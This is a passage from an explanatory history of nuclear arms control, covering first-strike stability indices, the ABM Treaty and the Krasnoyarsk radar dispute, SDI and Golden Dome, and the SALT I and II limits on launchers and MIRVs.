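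Some secret weapons would have strengthened deterrence. McRae and colleagues pointed out that hidden missiles are invulnerable as long as they stay hidden, so a state that concealed a few dozen would be more certain that it could retaliate. They expected that neither side could rule out such concealment by inspection. A breach like this could damage confidence in a treaty without making a successful first strike more feasible.

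However, cheating gains an attacker more when forces are small. Suppose a treaty allowed each side only 100 silos and 100 warheads. Firing one warhead at each silo would leave 20 silos intact, and another 100 secret warheads would reduce that to four. The breach would remove 80 percent of the surviving force, compared with 8 percent in the first example. Schelling argued in 1960, against hopes for complete disarmament, that cheating has greater consequences in a world with few arms. The kind of breach also matters. A secret way to track submarines, or a defence able to stop 40 missiles, would help an attacker far more than another 100 warheads.

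### Measuring the pressure to strike first

Whether a force can retaliate does not settle how tempting a first strike would look in a crisis. A leader who fears an attack has to compare two costs. By going first, the leader's country suffers whatever the other side can still fire back. By waiting, it risks suffering a full attack. Suppose waiting costs nothing if the other side was never going to strike. The expected cost of waiting is then the cost of going second multiplied by the probability of an attack. Going first looks cheaper when

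probability of an attack > cost of going first / cost of going second

If the ratio on the right is 0.6, a leader who is more than 60 percent sure of being attacked does better by striking first. If the ratio is 0.97, the leader has to be more than 97 percent sure. If it is 1 or more, even a leader who is certain of being attacked does no better by striking first.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) uses this comparison to judge the superpowers' forces. Its index multiplies one side's ratio by the other's. An index near 1 means that neither side has much reason to strike first, and an index near zero means that at least one is under heavy pressure to do so. Multiplying the ratios reflects Schelling's point that the fear is shared, because anything that tempts one side to strike gives the other more reason to expect an attack.

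To calculate the index, an analyst has to turn damage into a cost. In Canavan's version, the cost of having W warheads land on a country with V targets other than its missiles is 1 − e^(−W/V). This cost rises from 0 towards 1, and each additional warhead adds less than the one before. The examples below use this formula and count only the damage a side suffers itself. The two sides have identical forces and 1,000 such targets each. Each silo-based missile carries three warheads, and the side that strikes first aims 70 percent of its silo-based warheads at the other's silos, with a kill probability of 0.6. All submarines survive and fire at targets other than missiles.

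| Warheads on each side | Cost of going first | Cost of going second | Ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 in silos, none on submarines | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 3,000 in silos, 2,000 on submarines | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Both halved: 1,500 in silos, 1,000 on submarines | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Only silos halved: 1,500 in silos, 2,000 on submarines | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

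Adding submarines nearly removes the advantage of going first, because the attacker suffers almost as much as its victim. With submarines included, halving the whole arsenal makes the index worse, while halving only the silo-based missiles makes it slightly better. If each side also counts the damage it fails to do to the other, the values change but stay in the same order.

Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the actual forces of the 1980s. They judged that cuts alone would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the totals. They recommended that any reductions be paired with safer basing. Two years later, in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) called first-strike stability robust, though they expected competitive nationwide missile defences to erode it.

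Forces with a higher index are not always safer. In the table, an across-the-board cut raises the pressure to strike first but reduces the damage if war happens anyway. A government that thinks war is more likely to start by accident than by calculation could reasonably prefer the smaller forces. The results also depend on the cost formula and the attacker's choice of targets. Canavan found that when the attacker adjusts its targets to the size of the forces, very deep cuts, to 100 missiles a side, bring the index close to 1 even for three-warhead missiles in silos. He also noted that some Russian analysts used the cost of going second alone as their measure, which gave very different results from the ratio.

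### Why retaliate after deterrence has failed?

A threat to retaliate can deter an attack even if both governments know that the victim, with its cities already in ruins, would gain nothing by destroying the other side's. Before striking, the attacker would have to be almost certain that the victim would hold back. Suppose the attacker would lose 50 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from a successful strike. A 2 percent chance of retaliation is then enough to cancel the gain. The victim might retaliate out of anger, and its government can also issue orders in advance or delegate the decision. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, observes that military commanders given such authority might see their task mainly as carrying out missions such as destroying the enemy.

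This reply works well for an attack on a country's own territory but less well for an attack on its allies. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, with nuclear weapons if necessary, against Soviet armies it expected to be stronger. If the Soviet Union could always retaliate, why would an American president start a nuclear war over West Berlin? *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes how Schelling tried to answer this in a paper that President John F. Kennedy read in July 1961. He proposed using a few nuclear weapons to raise the shared risk of general war until the Soviet Union backed down. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that if three weapons brought six in reply and six brought twelve, one side would eventually seize the advantages of a first strike instead.

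Schelling was therefore advising the United States to reassure the Soviet Union that it would not launch a surprise attack and, at almost the same time, to frighten it with the possibility of escalation. The essay treats these aims as contradictory, and they do conflict. A government that relies on nuclear threats to protect its allies has a reason to keep some counterforce weapons, even if it would prefer a stable balance at home.

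### Leaders who do not calculate

Deterrence also assumes that leaders will weigh costs sensibly in an extreme crisis, which Davis doubted. He studied how a leader might decide to strike first by writing short scenarios, comparing them with research on human judgment, and arranging the resulting lines of reasoning in a decision model. Most of these lines of reasoning involved desperation and fatalism more than any hope of winning. A leader might conclude that total war was inevitable and imminent, that the enemy was almost certain to strike first, or that striking first offered the only chance of survival, however small.

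A safe retaliatory force makes the last of these beliefs false, but a leader could still hold it. A leader who is completely certain that an attack is coming will not be deterred even at a ratio of 0.97. Davis therefore thought analysts put too much emphasis on calculations about forces. He wanted governments to prepare leaders through war games, present information in ways that would expose dangerous ideas, and keep repeating that even a first strike could not limit the damage to a level the country would survive. He also saw reason for optimism, because political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations and tend to care enormously about avoiding any destruction of their homeland.

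Davis also identified a weakness that the survivor formula doesn't account for. Plans to destroy the enemy's political leaders and command posts are more likely to succeed in a first strike than in a second, so they create pressure to strike first even if every submarine is safe. Forty surviving missiles do not deter an attack if no one is left to order their launch, which is why Wohlstetter treated the decision to retaliate as a separate hurdle.

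### Accidents and false alarms

Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike can reduce the risk of accidental war, which deterrence cannot prevent, by giving leaders time to check whether a warning is real. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who commanded the US Navy in the late 1950s, argued that missile submarines would remove the pressure to launch on uncertain evidence. If the president waited and the warning proved real, the submarines could still retaliate. Burke was competing with the Air Force for money, but his argument follows from the submarines' ability to survive an attack.

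In Schelling's model of warning systems, two sides without second-strike capability can each make their system more sensitive, which improves the chance of detecting a real attack but also raises the chance of attacking because of a false alarm. If each side takes the other's system as given, both may choose settings so sensitive that both end up in greater danger, which is another prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two identical rivals would do better by agreeing to have no warning systems at all. An agreement on less sensitive settings would be hard to enforce because, although each side can observe whether the other has put its missiles in submarines, neither can observe how long the other will wait before deciding that an alarm is real.

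In practice, secure forces did not end the readiness to fire quickly. Two decades after both countries had acquired large retaliatory forces, the Soviet Union still kept most of its land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. A state with most of its warheads in silos has a reason to do this, because launching before an attack arrives lets it use missiles that would otherwise be destroyed. Launching that early also leaves very little time to discover that a warning is false.

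### Whether Soviet planners agreed

American strategists developed these ideas largely by imagining that Soviet leaders would respond to vulnerability as the strategists themselves would. According to Colby and Gerson's volume, they had little if any evidence for this, and the Soviet archives that might settle the question remain closed. McRae and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that Soviet leaders cared less about lives and more about industry and territory than Western leaders did, so their calculations counted damage to industry as well as deaths.

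The Soviet diplomatic record supports neither view fully. Gromyko's warning about bombers over the Arctic shows that Soviet officials understood how two frightened sides could start a war neither intended. Yet when experts from both blocs met in Geneva later in 1958, the Soviet delegation rejected a purely technical discussion of inspection. It wanted to address what it saw as the sources of the danger, and proposed cutting foreign troops in Europe by a third and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The conference ended without an agreement.

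Deterrence can work even if the two sides hold different theories of nuclear war. A Soviet general who believed in fighting and winning a nuclear war still could not have won one if American submarines could destroy Soviet cities afterwards. Both countries spent heavily on making their forces survivable, which suggests that each took the danger of a disarming attack seriously. But the spending does not show whether Moscow accepted mutual vulnerability or hoped to fight and win, because survivable forces are useful in either case.

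Whether a government accepts mutual vulnerability matters more for a treaty than for deterrence. A government that accepts it has little to gain from breaking a limit, while one still looking for a way out may value a breach that could provide it. American officials had not always accepted mutual vulnerability either. In 1955 a committee under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, foresaw a time when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other regardless of who struck first. It called that prospect unstable and dangerous, and urged the United States to develop whatever technology might postpone it or offer an escape. A working defence against ballistic missiles would have offered one.

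## Limits on missile defence: the ABM Treaty

A defence that could not stop a full nuclear attack might still stop most of a weak retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of destroying one warhead. If a rival launches 1,000 warheads, the interceptors destroy about 70 and 930 get through. But if the country strikes first and leaves its rival with 40 single-warhead missiles, as in the earlier example of 1,000 silos, it can fire two interceptors at each warhead fired in retaliation. Each warhead then has a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of getting through, so about three or four of the 40 do.

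A hundred interceptors would have mattered little to the superpowers of the 1980s, because both could also retaliate from submarines. In the earlier first-strike stability example, 2,000 submarine warheads on each side raised the index from 0.36 to 0.93, where 1 means neither side has much reason to strike first. If each side could also shoot down 140 of the warheads aimed at its cities and industry, the index would fall only to 0.92. If each could shoot down 2,000, the defences would cancel the submarines' effect and return the index to 0.36. Kent and Thaler similarly thought a small defence might be able to handle accidental launches and attacks by third countries without undermining stability between the superpowers.

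### Why a ban was cheap to accept

In his 1964 study of damage limitation, Kent estimated that the United States would have to spend $28 billion on shelters, interceptors and other measures for 70 percent of its people to survive a Soviet attack. If the Soviet Union then added missiles, the United States would have to spend $0.80 for every Soviet dollar to keep survival at 70 percent, or $1.70 to keep it at 90 percent. These published figures converted Soviet costs at the official exchange rate. Kent later corrected them by assuming that a missile cost the Soviet Union about as much as it cost the United States, which raised the first figure to about $2 and the second to probably $6. At the 70 percent level, the case against defence therefore depended on this correction.

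Kent recalls that McNamara, who saw the corrected figures, called this a race the United States would probably not win and should avoid. Even if 70 percent of Americans survived, critics would point to some 60 million dead. McNamara suggested negotiating a treaty against nationwide defences instead, which might lead to limits on offensive weapons.

Such a ban did not require either side to give up protection it could realistically expect to have. Without one, both would pay for a race (the payoff R) and end up about as vulnerable as before. President Lyndon Johnson made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in a secret letter of January 1967 (quoted at length in Perkovich's *No Losers*). He wrote that he was under pressure to deploy defences and to build more weapons to penetrate Soviet defences. If he gave in, he expected Kosygin to feel compelled to do the same, at "colossal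 costs" to both countries and with little gain in security.

Even a suspected defence could set off such a race. In the 1960s American intelligence suspected that the Soviet Union was installing interceptors at about 40 sites around Tallinn, in Estonia, but could estimate their effectiveness only as somewhere between 20 and 80 percent. American planners assigned 200 warheads to destroy the sites. Kent defended the number by assuming the worst case, 15 interceptors at each site and 80 percent effectiveness. On these assumptions, if the United States attacked with 1,000 warheads, 520 would reach their other targets if planners ignored the sites, and 694 would if the first 200 were aimed at the sites. Soviet missile defences also contributed to the American decision to deploy MIRVs.

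### What the treaty banned

The main rules in the text of the ABM Treaty (1972) fit in a short table.

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| I | No defence of the whole country, and no "base" for one |
| III | Two sites for each side, one around the capital and one around an ICBM field, with up to 100 interceptors at each |
| V | No development, testing or deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles |
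| VI | No giving air-defence missiles or other weapons the ability to stop strategic missiles. New early-warning radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward |
| IX | No transfer of ABM systems to other states, and no deployment abroad |
| XII | No interference with the other side's satellites and other monitoring equipment, and no deliberate concealment |

A protocol signed in 1974 reduced the number of sites each side was allowed from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its defence of the missile silos near Grand Forks, North Dakota, according to FAS's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*. Each side could switch to the other kind of site, but only once.

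The limits on radars mattered as much as the limits on interceptors. A factory can produce interceptors fairly quickly, but a large radar takes years to build and is too big to hide from a satellite. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a State Department memorandum written by Nitze and Timbie in September 1988, explains that both sides recognised this in 1972 and limited large radars for that reason. By limiting these radars, Article VI kept either side from building a national defence before the other had time to respond.

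Radars can also make a small number of interceptors much more effective. In 1991 Kent, an American general, estimated how far 200 Soviet interceptors would weaken an American attack. He assumed that each interceptor had a 0.7 chance of success and that the United States would fire 1,000 warheads at 1,000 targets of unequal value. If the defenders had to engage warheads at random, they would save 14 percent of the total value. Adding 400 light decoys would cut that to 11 percent. But if a forward radar could work out where each warhead was heading, the defenders could protect the most valuable targets and, in an attack without decoys, save nearly a third of the total value.

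### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American intelligence detected a large, unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It stood about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and faced north-east across Soviet territory, although Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of the country. According to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, General Richard Ellis, the American representative on the Standing Consultative Commission, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

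The Soviets seem to have chosen the location to save money. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), relies on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. They recount that Soviet planners needed early warning of missiles from the north-east, but a lawful site such as Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure for construction. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site and used space tracking as the cover story.

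The technical evidence supports this account. A group from the US Congress visited the radar in 1987 and found ordinary windows, an outside power supply and no protection against nuclear blast. Its low frequency suited long-range warning better than guiding interceptors. But the United States had good reason to object, because a few more radars in the wrong places could have become the base for a national defence.

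The two governments argued about the radar for six years. Moscow accused Washington of breaching the treaty too, because the United States had put a new radar at Thule in Greenland and was building another at Fylingdales in Britain. Washington answered that it was modernising existing radars. In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials set out their options in an internal paper, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They preferred a trade in which both sides would stop work on the disputed radars. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries agreed to stay in the treaty for ten years. This suggests that they valued American restraint more than the radar.

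The Soviet government made a similar offer in public the following year. Washington refused to give anything in return for the correction of a breach. In August 1988 the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) warned that it might declare the radar a "material breach", which could justify a proportionate response, and ruled out any START agreement until the radar was gone. Nitze and Timbie wanted the Soviet Union to demolish both antennas and their buildings, but not the power supply, so that rebuilding would take as long as the 1972 negotiators had intended.

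Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and in September 1989 his government agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "constituted an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition had begun by May 1990.

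The commission had settled smaller disputes. When the United States complained that Soviet air-defence radars at a test range might be tracking strategic missiles, the activity stopped, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode". When parts of dismantled ABM radars turned up near a factory in Gomel, the Soviet Union let American inspectors examine them and later destroyed them. The Soviet Union gave up little by complying in these cases. The Krasnoyarsk radar, however, was an expensive project with powerful backers, and the commission could not order anyone to abandon it. The prospect of losing START appears to have done more than the commission to change Soviet policy. The United States could wait because the radar was still years from operating.

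### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The ten-year promise that Moscow wanted would have restrained President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Reagan announced the programme in March 1983, a few months before the discovery at Krasnoyarsk, and called for a defence of the whole country that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Early plans relied on orbiting rockets that would collide with Soviet missiles, and lasers and particle beams might follow. Deploying any of these would have violated the treaty.

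Supporters of SDI argued that new technology would make defence cheaper than offence. That would have reversed Kent's cost ratio and removed one of the main reasons for the ban. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that an American defence would force the Soviet Union to build up its offensive weapons. American officials reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, told Reagan in 1985 that even a probable Soviet national defence would require more American missiles. Kent and Thaler judged in 1990 that the first phase of SDI would exceed the level of defence that might leave stability intact.

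The programme also led to a dispute over the treaty's meaning. Article II defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. In 1985 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that this list was complete, so Article V's ban on space-based systems did not apply to lasers or other weapons based on new physical principles. On his reading, the United States could develop and test such weapons in space but could not deploy them without Soviet agreement. He argued that Soviet negotiators had resisted limits on future technology, and that a separate agreed statement about such technology would have been redundant if the treaty already covered it.

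The American negotiating records weaken Sofaer's case. In September 1971 the American delegate Sidney Graybeal asked whether Article V covered "any type of present or future components", and his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Karpov, agreed that it did. That December another American, Raymond Garthoff, proposed the word "currently" so that the definition would also include later inventories of weapons. Of the American negotiators, only Paul Nitze came to support Sofaer, and even he said the orbiting rockets were not a new technology, since they were interceptor missiles, which Article V plainly banned from space.

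Sofaer's reading would have shortened the response window, because a country that could test complete space-based weapons without limit might be ready to deploy a national defence soon after it left the treaty. Majorities in both houses of Congress blocked tests that the traditional reading prohibited. The Soviet Union at first refused to sign START until the two sides settled the question. It dropped that condition in September 1989, but said it would consider leaving START if the United States violated the traditional reading.

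### Withdrawal and Golden Dome

The United States never deployed SDI, and the treaty remained in force for a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001. American officials wanted to be free to build defences against missiles that Iran, North Korea or other "rogue" states might one day launch. Perkovich points out that Russia was complying with the treaty at the time, and attributes the decision partly to a belief that defence could come to dominate offence. The treaty ended in June 2002, and work began on a test site in Alaska within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

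The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not feel threatened. That was plausible while Russia had thousands of warheads and the United States had almost no interceptors. But in 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced new delivery systems and called them a direct response to the American withdrawal. Such weapons take many years to develop, so Russia's mild reaction in 2002 did not prove that ending the treaty would be harmless. However, Putin had an interest in blaming Washington for weapons that Russia might have wanted anyway.

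In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much more ambitious defence, later named Golden Dome, against missile attacks from any country, including Russia and China. By September 2026 its initial aims had narrowed. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would give priority to stopping attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on US leaders. The Pentagon plans to complete this first stage by 2028, mostly with existing equipment, and a second stage with newer technology by 2035.

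Protecting leaders from a surprise attack resembles the defence the 1972 treaty allowed around each capital. But Article V would have banned even testing the programme's space-based interceptors. Twelve contractors have passed initial ground tests for them, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a defence that would fulfil all of Trump's order. The two figures cover different systems and periods, so both could be right. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the budget office found even the larger system could not stop every missile in a big Russian or Chinese attack.

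*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that an ineffective system could still provoke an arms race, because rivals plan for what a defence may become as well as what it can do now. American planners did this when they assigned 200 warheads to the sites around Tallinn. Guetlein's narrower aims might reassure Moscow and Beijing if both governments could be sure the programme would stop there, but no treaty now limits its second stage.

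Russia can respond quickly by adding warheads to missiles it already has, which is lawful now that New START has lapsed. China has a smaller arsenal, so it has more reason to worry about how many of its missiles would survive an American first strike and then get through American defences. It is already expanding its missile force, and Perkovich expects Beijing to cite those defences as one reason. But the buildup began before Golden Dome, so Golden Dome cannot be its original cause.

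The Russian state media outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia, China, US to Hold Dialogue on Reducing Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the leaders of the three countries issued a joint declaration on 19 November 2026 promising dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The first negotiations on strategic arms began almost three years after Johnson's letter to Kosygin, and the ABM Treaty followed two and a half years later.

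## Limits on launchers and warheads: SALT and START

A limit on missile defence helps a country retaliate only if enough of its weapons survive an attack. That depends on how many accurate warheads the attacker can aim at them, so in 1972 the two governments paired the ABM Treaty with the Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. In documents held by the Aerospace Corporation, the American delegation said that later talks should reduce the threats to each side's retaliatory forces. It warned that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides didn't reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years. They didn't reach one in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

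### Why parity had to come first

A freeze keeps both sides roughly where they are, so a government that is far behind has little reason to accept one. In the early 1960s the United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons. For the Soviet Union, complying with a freeze would have meant permanent inferiority, while a race offered a chance to catch up. As long as Soviet leaders preferred a race to compliance, the threat of a race could not have held them to an agreement.

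The United States had its own reasons to resist parity. Cameron writes that by 1963 President Kennedy had realised an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. His administration still told West Germany and the US Senate that American superiority mattered, partly to reassure allies who relied on American protection.

The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967, but the Soviet Union was still building them and by the late 1960s was catching up. A freeze now suited both governments because the Soviet Union could keep what it had built, and the United States could halt a Soviet programme without giving up one of its own.

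The parity was only approximate. The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with about 2,350 launchers, counting both silos and submarine tubes, and the United States with 1,710. Besides capping submarine tubes, it limited the Soviet Union to 62 modern submarines and the United States to 44. Only the Soviet Union traded in old launchers to reach its ceiling on tubes. According to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, by November 1978 it had 950 tubes and only 1,398 ICBM launchers, while the United States still had 656 tubes.

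The United States could accept fewer launchers because it had far more heavy bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not count. Trachtenberg (2021), in *Overselling and Underperforming*, puts the Soviet strategic arsenal of 1972 at about 2,500 weapons, roughly a quarter of Norris and Cochran's combined total for that year. The two governments also disagreed about whose weapons to include in the comparison. Moscow claimed the right to add submarines if America's NATO allies did, and Washington rejected the claim.

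### Why the negotiators counted launchers

Satellites could photograph silos and missile submarines, but they could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. Each side could therefore check a limit on launchers without inspectors. Each would also have some warning of a breach, because a new silo takes time to build and a missile without a launcher is of little immediate use.

The Interim Agreement prohibited work on new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It also banned converting silos for heavy missiles, which kept the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the very large SS-9. But the agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles, so either could replace a single-warhead missile with one that carried several warheads without changing its launcher count.

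### What multiple warheads change

Suppose two sides each have 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying the silo it is fired at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to fire all 100 missiles to destroy 80. The attacker then has none left, while the other side has 20.

Now suppose every missile carries ten warheads. The attacker can fire 20 missiles, aim two warheads at each silo, destroy about 96 missiles and still have 80 of its own. The table also shows the case of three warheads per missile, the number on a fully loaded Minuteman III.

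| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles destroyed | Attacker's remaining missiles (warheads) | Victim's remaining missiles (warheads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 0 (0) | 20 (20) |
| 3 | 67 | 96 | 33 (99) | 4 (12) |
| 10 | 20 | 96 | 80 (800) | 4 (40) |

A first strike improves the attacker's position if each missile fired destroys more than one of the rival's missiles. When the attacker aims one warhead at each silo, a missile with m warheads destroys m × p missiles on average, where p is the probability that a warhead destroys its target. If p is 0.8, a single-warhead missile destroys an average of 0.8 missiles and a ten-warhead missile destroys eight.

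However, MIRVs do not make a first strike safe. In the example, the victim with ten-warhead missiles can retaliate with 40 warheads, twice as many as the victim with single-warhead missiles. Forty warheads is within the range that McRae and colleagues thought would do critical damage to the United States.

MIRVs make waiting to launch more dangerous. A country with ten-warhead missiles loses 960 of its 1,000 warheads if the other side fires first, so it has a strong reason to launch on an uncertain warning. The attacker would still have 800 warheads in reserve and could threaten to use them on cities if the victim retaliated.

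### Why SALT I left MIRVs alone

According to *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of superpower arms control, some American officials wanted to limit MIRVs in the first round of talks, including Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, and William Rogers, the secretary of state. Others, including the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to preserve the American lead. The United States began to deploy MIRVs while the talks were under way, four years before the Soviet Union did. The officials who prevailed preferred a MIRV race to a mutual ban, so there was no agreement on MIRVs for a treaty to enforce.

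The difficulty of monitoring warheads only partly explains why SALT I did not limit MIRVs. A missile needs flight tests before it can carry MIRVs reliably, and SALT II later used those tests to decide which missiles to count as MIRVed. A test ban in 1972 would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had a working system, but the United States had already finished testing its own.

The American lead soon looked less secure. Soviet ICBMs were larger, so they could eventually carry more warheads. In February 1974 American officials warned that the Soviet advantage in missile numbers and throw-weight (the payload a missile can carry), once "strategically meaningless", could now make a counterforce attack possible.

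As Schelling recognised, the Interim Agreement made this problem worse by limiting the number of targets but not the number of warheads. With one warhead on each missile, the Soviet ICBM force could have aimed about 1.5 warheads at each of the 1,054 American silos. Norris and Cochran put the number of Soviet ICBM warheads at 5,002 at the end of 1980, or about 4.7 for each silo. If each warhead had a 0.8 probability of destroying its target, two per silo would have left only about 42 silos intact. The agreement prevented the Soviet Union from adding silos but not warheads, and it did not lower the gain from striking land-based missiles first.

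The danger to American silos was smaller than it appears from these numbers. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, the Soviet Union struggled to make its MIRVs accurate enough for such an attack, and Washington did not know this. If each warhead had only a 0.4 chance of destroying its silo, firing two at each would have left about 380 silos intact. The United States also kept most of its warheads on submarines and bombers.

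Soviet planners had more reason to worry. American analysts estimated that as many as 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike, but by 1979 the real number was about 300 out of 1,398. Researchers at Soviet military institutes had foreseen the problem in the late 1960s. One of them, Yuri Mozzhorin, recalled telling Brezhnev that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter aggression, and from 1974 the Soviet Union put its new missiles in much stronger silos. Even 300 surviving missiles could have devastated the United States, so neither side had lost its second-strike capability, but both had more to lose by letting the other strike first than they had in 1972.

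### SALT II's limits and counting rules

SALT II set equal ceilings for both countries, with lower limits on MIRVs within the total. The last two columns give the numbers each government declared when it signed the treaty in June 1979.

| What the treaty counted | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
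| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The negotiators relied on flight tests to count MIRVs without looking inside missiles. Once a country had tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. If it had developed and tested a type of launcher for such missiles, every launcher of that type counted too, whatever was inside. These rules sometimes led to overcounting, but they made MIRVs much harder to hide.

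The treaty also prohibited either side from putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had tested on that type by May 1979. The limit was ten for the Soviet SS-18 and six for the smaller SS-19. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven but never deployed it with more than three, and it promised to stay at three. Each side could introduce one new type of light ICBM. Changing an existing missile's length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight by more than 5 percent made it a new type.

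These rules did little to protect silos. The Soviet Union had 608 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs and was allowed 820. If it had filled that allowance with 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, those missiles would have carried 6,152 warheads, almost six for each American silo.

But a firm limit on warheads could have made another way of protecting missiles work. President Jimmy Carter planned to move the MX, a new American ICBM with multiple warheads, among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviet Union would not know which ones held missiles. Aiming two warheads at every shelter would have taken 9,200, far more than the treaty allowed on Soviet MIRVed ICBMs. Without a limit, the Soviet Union could have answered more shelters with more warheads. The plan was unpopular in Nevada and Utah, where the shelters would have been built, and President Reagan rejected it.

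### Why both sides kept an unratified treaty

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside. Both governments still promised to observe it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" in his 1980 campaign, but in May 1982, according to the Federation of American Scientists, he promised not to weaken the two SALT agreements as long as Moscow showed equal restraint.

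The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported this policy. They feared what the Soviet Union could do without the treaty, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy*, published in June 1986. Supporters of SALT II estimated that the Soviet Union could add more than 6,000 warheads just by loading more onto its SS-18s, and that the United States could not match this. In the payoff table's terms, R looked worse than C to the American military.

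Their estimate probably exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union could act. Adding 6,000 warheads to 308 missiles would have meant about 30 on each, three times as many as the Soviet Union had tested. New flight tests would have given the United States some warning.

Both sides also gave up fairly little by observing the treaty, because they could meet the limits by scrapping old weapons. To stay within the two SALT agreements, the Soviet Union had dismantled more than 1,000 missiles and 14 submarines since the early 1970s. The United States scrapped old submarines as new ones entered service. When Reagan ordered the scrapping of two more in 1986, he said that refurbishing them would cost too much, regardless of the treaty.

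Critics thought the United States was giving up more. In *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, Holmes (1985) calculated that the United States would have to dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads from MIRVed missiles by 1991, while the Soviet Union would have to dismantle 558 missiles, only 112 of them MIRVed. Holmes also complained that the Soviet Union was at least 250 launchers and bombers over the ceiling of 2,250.

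That excess almost exactly equals the gap between the ceiling and the total of 2,504 that Moscow had declared in 1979. The Soviet Union had apparently kept its total steady without making the cuts that ratification would have required. Some deadlines for those cuts ran from the treaty's entry into force, which never happened, and the others fell in 1981. Informal observance therefore seems to have prevented growth better than it produced reductions.

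Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. His later *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, gives Soviet violations, including the deployment of a second new type of ICBM, as the main reason. The United States passed the SALT ceiling of 1,320 on 28 November, when it deployed its 131st bomber with long-range cruise missiles.

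Neither side then rushed to use its freedom. Reagan said he did not expect the number of American strategic weapons to grow appreciably, and the United States told Moscow it would not deploy more launchers and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union had, unless the threat changed significantly. Five years later, START I still counted ten warheads on each SS-18. Both governments had another reason for restraint, since by then they were negotiating deeper cuts. But their behaviour also suggests that neither had ever had much to gain from exceeding the SALT II limits.

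### START I and the halving of heavy missiles

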